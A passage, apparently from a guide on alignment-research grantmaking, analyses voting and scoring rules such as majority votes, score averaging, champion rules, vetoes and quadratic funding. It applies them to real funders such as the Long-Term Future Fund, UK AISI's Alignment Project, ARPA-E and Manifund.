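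If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such voters, the majority is right 75.3% of the time.

Three voters are only slightly more accurate than one, and the gain comes entirely from the cases where they all agree. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous panel is right 77% of the time. A panel that splits two to one is right only 60% of the time, the same as one voter, because the dissenter's vote cancels one of the majority's. So even under the theorem's generous assumptions, the two-to-one vote against Theory is no stronger evidence than a single opinion, and the same is true of each of Evaluations' two-to-one wins.

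Those assumptions rarely hold on a grant panel. Voters who rely on the same write-up, for example, are not independent. Suppose that half the time all three voters rely on the same write-up and vote alike, and half the time they judge separately. The majority is then right 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 64.8% = 62.4% of the time, which halves the small gain over a single voter.

The assumption that each voter is right more than half the time is harder to check. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. Experts who do well on ordinary proposals could easily fall below 50% on unusual ones, especially if they share a prejudice against unfamiliar ideas. Even a competent panel can do worse than its best member. If one person is right 80% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 74.4% of the time, so a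 funder who knows which member is best would do better to follow that person.

The theorem also needs a correct answer, and there may not be one when the voters disagree about which outcomes matter.

### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

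1. The rule produces a consistent group ranking whatever rankings people submit.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. The group's order for any two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
4. No one person's ranking always settles the group's.

Majority voting on pairs fails the first condition. Suppose Ana had given Theory a 3 instead of a 1, and Ben had given Oversight a 4 instead of a 2. Evaluations would still beat all the others, but the votes would not settle who should get a second grant. Interpretability would beat Theory, Theory would beat Oversight, and Oversight would beat Interpretability, all by two votes to one. If the panel compared two of these and then put the winner against the third, the third would always win, so whoever set the order of the votes would in effect choose who got the second grant.

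The Borda count fails the third condition. Suppose two more interpretability groups apply. Ana ranks both just below Interpretability, her favorite, and above Evaluations, while Ben and Cho rank both somewhere below Interpretability. With six projects, a first place is worth 5 points, so Evaluations gets 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 and Interpretability gets 5 + 3 + 3 = 11. Interpretability now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. Groups working in the same research direction could gain an advantage this way by submitting many similar proposals, even if none of them is good.

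Given Arrow's theorem, a panel using rankings should decide which failure it is most willing to accept. For example, a funder who trusts one expert far more than the rest might reasonably let that expert's ranking settle everything, which gives a consistent order. Not every vote goes wrong, however. With the original rankings, pairwise votes also put the four projects in a consistent order.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so a panel can avoid the problem by scoring proposals instead. An average of scores meets all four conditions if adding a proposal doesn't lead anyone to rescore the others. But the panel then has to deal with some experts scoring more generously than others.

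### Reasons to misreport

So far the evaluators have reported their honest opinions. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that evaluators will sometimes have a reason not to. Their theorem covers any rule that picks one winner without using chance and under which at least three options could win. Unless one person's ranking always decides, some voter will in some situation get a result they prefer by misstating their views. Gibbard's proof covers scores as well as rankings.

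Ana is in such a situation if the funder backs the project with the highest average. With her honest scores, Evaluations averages 6 and Interpretability, her favorite, averages 5. If she lowers her score for Evaluations from 6 to 2, its average drops to 4.67 and Interpretability wins. Ben can't do anything similar for Theory, which averages only 4 even though he already gives it a 10.

The theorem proves only that such opportunities exist, and evaluators who care about the result may still be honest. Ana also has to guess what the others will say, because her trick would fail if Cho liked Evaluations more than Ana expected. A funder can make such guesses harder by collecting all the scores before sharing any of them.

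A yes-or-no vote on a single grant has only two possible outcomes, so the theorem doesn't apply and nobody gains by lying about that grant. But when several grants share a fixed budget, an evaluator may vote against a decent project to save money for a better one, and colleagues may mistake this for a low opinion of the project.

Panels choosing an amount of money can also avoid the problem by taking the median, provided each person has an ideal figure and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Suppose Ana would give Theory nothing, Cho would give it $200,000 and Ben would give it $2 million. The mean is about $733,000, and Ben could raise it to $1.07 million by asking for $3 million. The median stays at $200,000 whatever Ben asks for above that, so he has no reason to exaggerate. But the median doesn't reflect how far Ben is from the others, which may be the most important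 fact about the disagreement.

### Voting on the reasons or on the grant

A panel usually has to explain its decisions, and voting can make that difficult. Suppose all three evaluators agree that a project should be funded only if its method would work on future models and the failure it is meant to prevent is likely.

| | Would the method work? | Is the failure likely? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
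| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cho | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the panel thinks the method would work, and a majority thinks the failure is likely. Everyone accepts that these two conditions together justify a grant, yet the panel rejects the project by two votes to one. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma. Each evaluator is consistent, but the rejection letter would state findings that support funding the project.

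The panel can decide on the grant by voting on the two conditions or by voting on the grant directly, and the choice affects which mistakes it makes. Suppose each evaluator judges each condition correctly 70% of the time and all their errors are independent. If both conditions hold, a panel that votes on the conditions funds the project 61% of the time. A panel that votes on the grant funds it 49% of the time, because each member has to get both judgments right to vote yes. If only one condition holds, the panel wrongly funds the project 17% of the time when it votes on the conditions and 11% of the time when it votes on the grant.

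The gap between the two voting rules widens as a project depends on more conditions. With four conditions that all hold, voting on each one separately leads to a grant 38% of the time, compared with 15% for a direct vote. Alignment proposals often depend on long chains of assumptions, so a direct vote will tend to reject them even when a majority would accept every assumption. A direct vote may be the right policy for a funder who worries more about wasting grants than about missing breakthroughs.

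But voting on conditions works only if the panel agrees on which conditions to list. Ben might want to fund a theory project because it could explain why alignment is hard, even if its method never works on a real model. A vote on the two conditions would leave out that reason.

In part of the Safeguarded AI program run by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, reviewers score each criterion and also the proposal as a whole. The final scores indicate the reviewers' overall view and are "not numerical sums or averages." This lets a reviewer support a proposal that is outstanding on one criterion and weak on another, but makes it harder to find out afterward why two reviewers disagreed.

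### How the Long-Term Future Fund voted

The Long-Term Future Fund is a useful real case because its managers explained their rule and knew that they disagreed. The fund reported using "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion" in its April 2019 round (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). By the end of 2020, it based its decisions on the managers' average score.

According to its 2023 account of its grantmaking, the Long-Term Future Fund assigned each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who assessed the project and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add scores. The fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold, which had historically varied between 2.0 and 2.5 but had risen to 2.9 because money was short. From March 2022 to March 2023, it funded 263 of 878 applications, for about $9.1 million in total.

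Averaging scores can approve a grant that a majority would turn down. If three managers give scores of +5, +2 and +2, the mean is 3.0, which passes a threshold of 2.9 even though two of the three scored the grant below it. In a public Q&A, a respondent for the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) presented this as an advantage, because an excited minority could get a grant through as long as the others weren't strongly against it. The respondent thought the mechanism was close to optimal.

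When one manager strongly favors a project, the threshold determines how much the others must like it. If one of three managers gives +5, the other two must average more than 0.5 at a threshold of 2.0, more than 1.25 at 2.5, and more than 1.85 at 2.9. So when money ran short and the fund raised its threshold, it also made it harder for one enthusiastic manager to get a contested project funded.

Strong opponents have more power than strong supporters under this rule. At a threshold of 2.5, a single −5 blocks a grant on any panel of up to four people, even if everyone else gives +5. The fund did not need a formal veto against harmful grants as long as few managers scored each application.

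If a 5 from Ana, Ben or Cho counts as a 0 on this scale, Evaluations averages +1, Interpretability 0 and the other two −1, so the fund would have rejected all four. The conversion is rough, but it shows that a project everyone finds merely decent is unlikely to be funded when its average must clear a high threshold. Projects of that kind won most of the earlier votes.

The managers' real disagreements were similar to the invented ones. In *What kinds of grants tend to be most controversial among fund managers?*, Linch Zhang, one of the managers, wrote that some research excited one or a few of them while others considered it useless for "saving the world". Sometimes one manager championed a project because of their own understanding of it. In other cases nobody found the idea convincing, but the applicant had done good work before or had impressive endorsements, and the managers disagreed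 about how much that should count. They also disagreed about how to weigh large possible benefits against large possible harms, and about unusually high stipends. Another manager added that disputes seemed more common over governance, outreach and forecasting, where the route to impact is less direct than in technical research.

The Long-Term Future Fund's scores were probably least informative when managers disagreed sharply. In its 2023 account, the fund acknowledged that its scoring lacked precision except near the threshold. Managers were mostly trying to judge whether a grant would clear the threshold, so they scored less carefully when a grant seemed clearly good or clearly bad. If one manager gives +5 and another gives −3, neither score is near the threshold, and the average depends on two numbers that neither manager had much reason to get right. Managers could have rescored such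 applications more carefully once they saw the split.

One manager suggested in 2020 that the fund could look back at grants whose scores had varied widely, to learn whether it should seek more consensus or fund anything that excited at least one manager. This would have been a good test, and the fund eventually had many grants to draw on. According to EA Funds, its parent organization, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 onward. However, the test would leave out the contested applications that the fund rejected.

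The Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it, so its listing in the *Funding* directory is out of date. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, which uses the S-process instead of a vote. About $0.9 million more will start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. In its launch announcement, the new fund promises quick decisions and quarterly reports but gives no rule for combining scores.

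The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), where some of the same managers plan to continue working part-time, still uses the averaging rule. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives the same scale and a likely threshold of 2.5 to 3. Under this process, the other managers read the principal investigator's assessment before they score, which saves time and spreads knowledge of the project but means their scores are not independent. ARM Fund could get a second independent score, and keep most of these benefits, by asking one other manager to score each application before reading the assessment.

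### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

UK AISI's Alignment Project received many more applications and used a more formal process. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The organizers shortlisted 101 of them, at most one in eight, and funded 60, or 59% of the shortlist.

The first stage therefore eliminated around 700 proposals and the second only 41. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave first-stage applicants only 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also described their previous research. Reviewers judged relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and whether the team was likely to deliver. The planned timetable allowed one week between the application deadline and the first-stage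 results. If the organizers kept to it, they assessed more than 110 applications a day, which left little time to resolve a disagreement about whether an unfamiliar theory was brilliant or worthless.

Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a research sponsor assigned by UK AISI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. The guidance required the final panel to be independent of the sponsors. This is sensible because someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will find it hard to judge neutrally.

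The guidance also allowed each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria. If the funders had to agree, a disputed project would need broad support, but if any of them could fund it alone, one convinced funder would be enough. UK AISI didn't say which rule applied, only that the final decisions would be based on "this review(s)".

Neither the guidance nor the announcement of the awards explains how the organizers settled disagreements. UK AISI doesn't say how many reviewers scored each proposal, how it weighted the five criteria, or how it combined the scores. It also doesn't say whether the moderation board could overrule the reviewers, or how often it did. An unsuccessful applicant whose proposal, like Theory, got one 10 and two 1s couldn't tell from these documents whether the board had discussed it at length or it had been rejected because of its average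 score.

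## Should one enthusiastic expert be enough to fund a project?

A champion rule, which funds any project that at least one evaluator strongly supports, would have funded that applicant. The highest score from Ana, Ben or Cho is 10 for Theory, 9 for Interpretability, 8 for Oversight and 6 for Evaluations. If each project needs $1 million, the funder's $3 million goes to the three projects that most of the panel dislikes, and Evaluations gets nothing.

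Theory still leads after adjusting for Ben's generosity. Relative to each evaluator's average, the best scores are +4.75 for Theory, +4.5 for Interpretability, +3.5 for Oversight and +1.5 for Evaluations, the same order as the unadjusted best scores.

### Why one supporter might be enough

The argument for funding a project on one expert's enthusiasm begins with the claim that a few projects produce most of the value. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that more than half of startups with venture capital fail completely while a few bring enormous returns. Citations to medical research are also unevenly distributed, though less extremely. Nobody has comparable figures for alignment research.

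If the claim holds, a funder can accept many failed grants for the sake of a few very large successes, a policy known as hits-based giving. Suppose Theory would do 100 units of good if it succeeded and none if it failed, while Evaluations would reliably do 6. Theory is the better bet if its chance of success is above 6%. But a funder who made 20 such grants, each with a 6% chance of success, would have a 29% chance of seeing them all fail. If the true chance of success were only 3%, the chance that all 20 fail would be 54%. A funder therefore learns little from a long losing streak about whether the champion has good judgment.

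The argument also depends on the idea that enthusiasm can reflect knowledge the other evaluators lack. Ben may have worked with the Theory team or know a proof technique that Ana and Cho have never used. The funder can test this by asking Ben to explain his 10. If Ana and Cho raise their scores after hearing him, he knew something useful. If they understand his reasons and still give the project a 1, their low scores count for more than before, because they now know what he knows.

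The remaining premise is that panels filter out unusual ideas. Reviewers may be biased against novelty, as the medical school experiment suggested, but even unbiased panels reject many good ideas if several people have to recognize the merit of each one. Suppose each of three evaluators, judging independently, has a 30% chance of recognizing a good unusual idea and a 10% chance of mistaking a bad one for a good one.

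| Support needed | Good ideas funded | Bad ideas funded |
|---|---:|---:|
| One evaluator | 66% | 27% |
| Two evaluators | 22% | 3% |
| All three | 3% | 0.1% |

If 50 of 1,000 unusual ideas are good, the champion rule funds about 33 good ones and 257 bad ones, while a majority vote funds about 11 good ones and 27 bad ones. The champion rule therefore funds about 22 more good ideas but requires about 250 more grants. It is better only if a good idea does more than about 11 times as much good as the same grant would do elsewhere. That seems plausible for a breakthrough in alignment theory, but not for a slightly better benchmark.

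### Why the highest score is usually too high

Funding projects by their highest score also favors those that one evaluator has overestimated. Suppose a project deserves a 5 and each evaluator's score has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of three scores will average 6.7, and the highest of ten will average 8.1. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Since a project that deserves a 5 will typically get about an 8 from the most enthusiastic of ten evaluators, a funder with a large panel needs a higher bar than one with a small panel.

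The funder can also discount high scores. A single reviewer's reliability is typically around 0.3, so a score 5 points above average predicts quality only about 1.5 points above average. If the average proposal gets a 5, Ben's 10 by itself predicts a 6.5, and the two 1s from Ana and Cho would lower the estimate further. This discount is too harsh if a few projects are far better than the rest, because an extreme score is then more likely to be accurate.

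A funder who believes that can average the projects' values instead of their scores. If each extra point doubles a project's value, as in the earlier example, Theory would stay ahead of Evaluations if 15 doubters each gave Theory a 1, but not if 16 did. Under a champion rule, the number of doubters wouldn't matter. Averaging is better when the doubters know as much as the champion, and the champion rule is better when only the champion can recognize what makes the project valuable.

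### What venture capital firms do

Many professional investors use a champion rule for some decisions. Malenko and colleagues surveyed managing partners at 55 of the largest US venture capital firms, and 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% of the firms let one partner go ahead regardless of the others, and another 30% do so unless someone vetoes the deal. Only 20% use a champion rule at the next stage, and even fewer use one for mature startups, where most firms want a majority or a consensus. The same firms change their rule as a startup grows, so differences between firms can't explain the pattern. *Catching outliers*, a later version of the study by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, reports that the firms say they use the rule to catch outliers.

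In their model, a project's value is the sum of two independent qualities, such as its team and its method, and a different partner judges each. If both qualities follow a bell curve, a total of six standard deviations above average is about 8,100 times as likely to come from two qualities at three standard deviations each as from one at six and the other at the average. An excellent project will then usually impress both partners, so requiring both to agree rejects few excellent projects.

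Now suppose that each quality is worth at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x, so that a few values are enormous. A total of 101 is then about 650 times as likely to consist of 100 and 1 as of two equal halves, so the best projects will usually impress only one of the two partners. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Malenko and colleagues quote, complains that averaging partners' scores selects "the mush in the middle".

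In a numerical example with five partners and 25 investments, Malenko and colleagues calculated the chance that at least one investment would return ten times its cost. It was 55.7% with a champion rule, 20.2% with a majority rule and 15% with unanimity. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not the records of real funds. The champion rule loses its advantage if partners gain enough personally from their pet projects, because they will then champion weak ones.

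In *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, Fitzgerald and Ray (2025) studied scores from a US startup accelerator that received more than 7,000 applications over three years and chose startups by their average score after a group interview. Ranking by the highest score instead would have replaced 48 of the chosen startups with 63 others. The 48 were less likely to go out of business and raised money more often, but there was some evidence that the 63 included more very large successes.

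The comparison is unfair to the champion rule, because the accelerator had invested in the 48 startups and not in the 63. Its money and training may explain some of the difference in survival. The large successes among the 63 are more impressive because they happened without that help, but the sample is too small to show how common such successes are.

Fitzgerald and Ray also found that enthusiasm doesn't always come from knowledge. When judges scored written applications alone, they rated founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or schooling 8–11% higher, and those judges' scores predicted success less well than other judges' did. This preference disappeared after group interviews and discussion. A funder can therefore let one person decide but require that person to discuss the project with colleagues first.

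*Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024) also supports looking beyond the average score. It covers 2,650 startups in 67 competitions, each scored by at least three judges. Among startups with the same average score, those that judges disagreed about more went on to raise more money, earn more revenue and be successfully sold or listed on the stock market more often. They were no more likely to fail. The effect appeared only among startups with unusual propositions, as one would expect if some judges saw value that others missed.

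Gius could follow losing startups as well as winners, which few studies of grants can do. But one business database had outcome data for only 1,060 of the startups and another for only 742, and the missing ones may have done worse. Some of the disagreement also came from unclear applications, since scores moved closer together after the startups revised their materials. An alignment funder should clear up that kind of confusion before treating a split panel as a good sign.

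A venture capital investor can't lose more than the investment, but an alignment research grant can do harm far beyond its cost. That difference matters for all of this evidence.

### Program directors who overrule reviewers

Some public agencies let a staff member act as the champion. ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, hires technical experts as program directors for three-year terms. Outside reviewers score each proposal, but the director recommends which ones to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the directors' choices with the reviewers' scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. The directors chose 31% of the proposals, which had three reviews each on average.

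Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would have been rejected if ARPA-E had funded only the proposals with the best average scores. That share would have been about 69% if the directors had ignored the scores. The directors therefore often overruled the reviewers, but agreed with them more than they would have by chance.

Directors also favored proposals that divided reviewers over others with the same average. When Goldstein and Kearney considered the highest and lowest scores together, each extra point on the highest score raised the chance of funding by 16 percentage points, while the lowest score made no clear difference. However, 47% of the finished projects would also have missed a cut based on their highest score, so the enthusiast in those cases was probably the director rather than a reviewer.

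In early results, the projects that average scores would have excluded did about as well as the rest. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, 2.6 points more likely to produce a patent application and 3.1 points more likely to attract investors, partners or customers. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero, but the margins of error run from 15 to 23 points, so a large effect is still possible. Projects with at least one very low score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. This may be chance, since it was one of 15 comparisons, or the critics may have noticed a real problem.

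Selection limits what a funder can conclude from these results. Directors presumably had a good reason each time they overruled a low score, so the low-scoring projects they funded were probably better than low-scoring proposals in general. The results also don't show that the directors chose better than the reviewers would have, because Goldstein and Kearney couldn't observe what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved. An agency could test this by funding some disputed proposals at random. It would also have to follow the projects for longer than the study's roughly six years, since a transformative energy technology can take decades.

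Staff who are given this freedom may not use it. The Good Science Project describes a program that let staff at the US National Science Foundation spend up to 5% of the agency's funds without normal peer review, but they spent only about 0.6% that way.

### Betting on people

Champions often believe in a researcher more than in a particular plan. The best-known evidence for funding people comes from the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which gives scientists long-term support and wide freedom to change direction. According to MIT News, the economists took 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, tracked their work through 2006, and compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of an NIH award for highly promising projects.

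The HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the comparison groups. Those groups had similar earlier achievements, but HHMI may have spotted promise that a publication record doesn't show. HHMI's funding also lasted longer than the typical NIH grant of three to five years, so the study can't isolate the effect of choosing people instead of projects.

The study compares what scientists did after different funders had chosen them. Even if HHMI's approach caused the whole difference, we would learn little about whether one enthusiast can pick the right people. An alignment funder could offer long, flexible grants like HHMI's and still have a panel choose who gets them.

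### Regranting at Manifund

Regranting is a champion rule in which each champion has a separate budget. Manifund has run a regranting program in AI safety every year since 2023. When it announced its 2025 program, Manifund had raised $2.25 million and named ten regrantors, including Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research. Each had at least $100,000 to grant without anyone else's agreement. Manifund encourages grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to new projects that larger funders haven't noticed, and can pay a grantee within a week of a recommendation. It argues that letting one person decide encourages speculative grants and makes it clear who is responsible for each result.

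Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants, worth about $2 million, in the 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026. The average grant was about $14,000, but eight projects received a total of $1.1 million. Seven of those eight had more than one backer, so a large share of the money went to projects that regrantors agreed on. The regrantors may not have judged the projects independently, because they publish their reasons and can read one another's.

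Some of the largest grants went to work only loosely related to alignment research. Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, got $365,000, and a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI got $100,000, $97,000 of it from one regrantor. Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to the group that runs LessWrong, though he noted that he had meant to fund individuals studying scheming. Donors who choose a regrantor for expertise in one area can't be sure their money will go to that area.

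Manifund's favorite success is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in 2023, its first research funding. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored its co-founder Jesse Hoogland, so he knew something about him that most funders didn't. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that, as an investment, the early grants would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had budgeted for regranting since the program began.

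That calculation measures how much a later funder was willing to pay, not how much Timaeus has reduced the risk from AI. The later funding isn't fully independent evidence either, since Manifund also says its regrantors' public comments probably helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, written for Manifund, Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found other money anyway, and credits the grants with getting it started several months sooner. A few months' head start may be well worth $143,000, but it is a much smaller achievement than making Resolution possible.

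Other grants also look good in hindsight. In October 2023, a $7,200 grant paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested the welfare of a Claude model. A $190,000 grant from Dan Hendrycks paid for a set of 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, which became a standard test of whether researchers can remove such knowledge from a model.

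Manifund has published much less about failures. Richardson mentions a 2024 overview of AI safety research that attracted about half as many LessWrong votes as the previous edition and never led to the polished version planned for policymakers. Nanda, who had helped fund it, was less impressed with it than Richardson. The grants listed as successes in Manifund's 2026 appeal don't show how many others failed, although hits-based giving should produce many failures.

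Manifund is assessing itself here, in appeals to donors, and it asks those donors for an extra 5% toward its own costs. It publishes every grant, so an outsider could check a random sample, which would be a much fairer test than a list of winners.

For 2026, Manifund wanted at least $2 million, enough for 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, and could increase the budgets of those who did well. It also hoped that employees of AI companies would pay for part of their own regranting. Manifund later listed people it would like to recruit, not all of whom had agreed, and proposed giving them $50,000 each if it raised $2 million. Giving more money to people with good records is sensible, but a record of a few dozen speculative grants may depend mostly on one lucky success.

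### What went wrong at the FTX Future Fund

Regranting became well known in AI safety in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund, which distributed money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed that November. In a short LessWrong discussion, *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026), Nathan Young asked what had gone wrong apart from the fraud. Young had heard that people in some friend groups performed for regrantors in the hope of getting money, and at least one story of a regrantor favoring people they found attractive. Young wanted stricter reporting of conflicts of interest.

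These reports are secondhand, and the only other participant was Manifund's Austin Chen. Still, a champion rule makes favoritism easier because nobody else has to find the applicant convincing. The Future Fund had kept its regrantors' identities private to avoid distorting relationships in the community. Chen respected its reasons but thought the secrecy may not have worked, and Manifund names its regrantors. When names and reasons are public, outsiders can spot conflicts of interest, but everyone also knows which regrantors to flatter.

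Chen thought the fund's major errors were good grants it failed to make, not bad grants it made. If so, the lesson of 2022 might be to choose more and better champions instead of restraining them. Five comments by two people can't establish that, and missed grants are even harder to count than failed ones.

### When ten funders judge one harmful project

Some bad projects do more than waste money; they leave the world worse off than if nobody had funded them. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, a larger group makes it more likely that someone will badly overestimate the benefits and go ahead. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the "unilateralist's curse".

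Suppose ten careful, unselfish funders are considering a project whose true value is −1. Each estimates its value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and funds it if the estimate is above 0. Any one funder will fund it only if their error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 15.9%. The probability that all ten decline is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18%, so the probability that at least one funds it is about 82%.

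The same calculation applies to ten evaluators under a champion rule, and to ten foundations that each decide by committee if an applicant can approach them in turn until one agrees. Shared errors reduce the problem. If all ten funders always made the same mistake, the chance would fall to 16%. The overlap in experts' thinking therefore offers some protection here, though it makes averaging less useful.

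In alignment, the clearest case against a champion rule is research that may advance dangerous capabilities, because nobody can withdraw a published method and people who had no part in the decision bear the harm. Under such a rule, an objection like the one to research on how abilities emerge wouldn't stop a grant if one evaluator disagreed with it. Hendrycks's grant for a set of questions about hazardous knowledge raises a similar issue. Even if that set was safe to publish, one person's confidence would be a weak safeguard for the next one.

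A champion rule is also harder to justify if bad ideas can do harm. In the example with 1,000 unusual ideas, a good idea had to do about 11 times as much good as the grant would do elsewhere. If every bad idea also did as much harm as the grant would do good elsewhere, a good idea would have to do about 22 times as much good.

### Vetoes, second opinions and spending caps

The table shows the chance of funding a harmful project (true value −1) and a good one (true value +1) under several rules, for ten evaluators with the same independent errors as before.

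| Rule | Harmful project | Good project |
|---|---:|---:|
| One evaluator estimates above 0 | 82% | over 99% |
| Two evaluators estimate above 0 | 49% | over 99% |
| Three evaluators estimate above 0 | 20% | over 99% |
| One evaluator estimates above +1 | 21% | over 99% |
| One estimates above 0, and anyone below 0 can veto | under 0.1% | 18% |
| One estimates above 0, and anyone below −1 can veto | 0.1% | 79% |

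An unrestricted veto stops almost every harmful project but also 82% of good ones, because a single overly pessimistic evaluator can block a project. Letting evaluators veto only when they expect serious harm works much better. A funder should also require them to explain how the harm would happen. Otherwise, a critic of interpretability like Shlegeris could block the research direction over a disagreement about where talent is most useful. That disagreement is a reason to give a project a low score, but not to stop others from funding it.

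Raising the champion's bar from 0 to +1 prevents most harmful grants without losing many good ones. People may raise their own bar somewhat without being told to when a single yes vote is enough. *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, by Piezunka and Schilke, reports an experiment in which 140 business students voted on nine startups in teams of three to five. Students approved 2.86 startups on average when one yes vote was enough for the team to invest, and 3.89 when two were necessary.

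This caution partly cancels the effect of a lower threshold. If votes are independent and every startup is equally appealing, a team of three voting yes at the higher rate would fund 40% of startups under a two-vote rule and 82% under a one-vote rule. At the lower rate the students actually showed, the one-vote rule would fund 68%. But the students shared a goal, and an evaluator with a favorite research direction has less reason to hold back.

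In the table, requiring two or three supporters hardly affects good projects because the table assumes that every evaluator has a fair chance of recognizing them. If most evaluators can't recognize a project's merit, as in the example with the 1,000 unusual ideas, requiring a second supporter defeats the purpose of letting one enthusiastic expert secure funding. The funder can instead ask a second person only whether the project could cause serious harm. Ideally this person works in a different research direction from the champion, and even someone who considers Theory a dead end can answer that question fairly. Asking one person one question need not delay a grant by more than a few days.

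Spending caps limit how much a mistaken champion can waste. A funder with $3 million could let Ana, Ben and Cho each spend $100,000 without the others' approval and require broader agreement for the other $2.7 million. Ben could pay the Theory team to test its most doubtful assumption, which would give the panel some evidence when the team asked for more money. The venture capital firms similarly let one partner approve seed investments but require a majority for later ones.

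A cap is much less useful against dangerous research, because a small grant can be enough to develop and publish a harmful method. A $5,000 project of that kind needs the same check for serious harm as a $5 million one.

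## Does quadratic funding suit questions of expertise?

A champion rule lets one person's strong belief decide a grant. Quadratic funding instead gives the most to projects that many people support with their own money. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, designed it for sponsors who want to pay for things that benefit many people but don't know which things those are. Anyone can contribute to any project. If c is one person's contribution, the project receives

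F = (Σ√c)²

A project's total funding, F, is calculated by taking the square root of each contribution, adding up the roots and squaring the sum. A matching fund pays the difference between F and what people gave.

If Ana, Ben and Cho each give $1 to Evaluations, it receives (√1 + √1 + √1)² = $9, of which $6 comes from the matching fund. If Ben alone gives $3 to Theory, it receives (√3)² = $3 and no match. Contributors gave $3 in both cases, but Evaluations gets three times as much because three people backed it. Multiplying out the square shows that each pair of contributors who give a and b adds 2√(ab) to the match. Evaluations has three pairs, which add $2 each, and Theory has none because Ben is its only contributor.

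### Why the formula works for a shared tool

The formula is meant to solve the free-rider problem. When everyone can use something once it exists, each person would rather let someone else pay for it. Suppose a large, a medium and a small research group would all use the same software tool. If the tool receives F thousand dollars, it is worth 6√F thousand dollars to the large group, 4√F thousand to the medium one and 2√F thousand to the small one. Each additional dollar of funding is then worth 3/√F, 2/√F and 1/√F dollars to them, respectively.

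If the groups simply donate, the large group pays until another dollar is worth only $1 to it, which happens at F = 9. The other two pay nothing, because another dollar would be worth only 67 cents to one and 33 cents to the other. But that dollar would be worth $2 to the three groups combined, so the tool is underfunded. The best level of funding is where another dollar brings exactly $1 of total benefit, which happens when 6/√F = 1, or F = 36.

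Under quadratic funding, one more dollar from contributor i raises the project's funding by Σ√c/√cᵢ dollars, the derivative of F with respect to cᵢ. Someone who supplies a tenth of the sum of the roots therefore moves $10 with each extra dollar, and will keep giving as long as that $10 of funding is worth more than $1 to them. If Vᵢ(F) is what the project is worth to contributor i, that person stops when

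Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ / Σ√c

The right-hand side is the person's share of the sum of the roots. The shares add up to 1, so adding this equation across all contributors gives ΣVᵢ′(F) = 1, the condition for the best level of funding. In the example, the groups give $9,000, $4,000 and $1,000, and the tool receives (3 + 2 + 1)² = 36 thousand dollars, of which $22,000 is the match. Benefit minus cost rises from $27,000 to $36,000.

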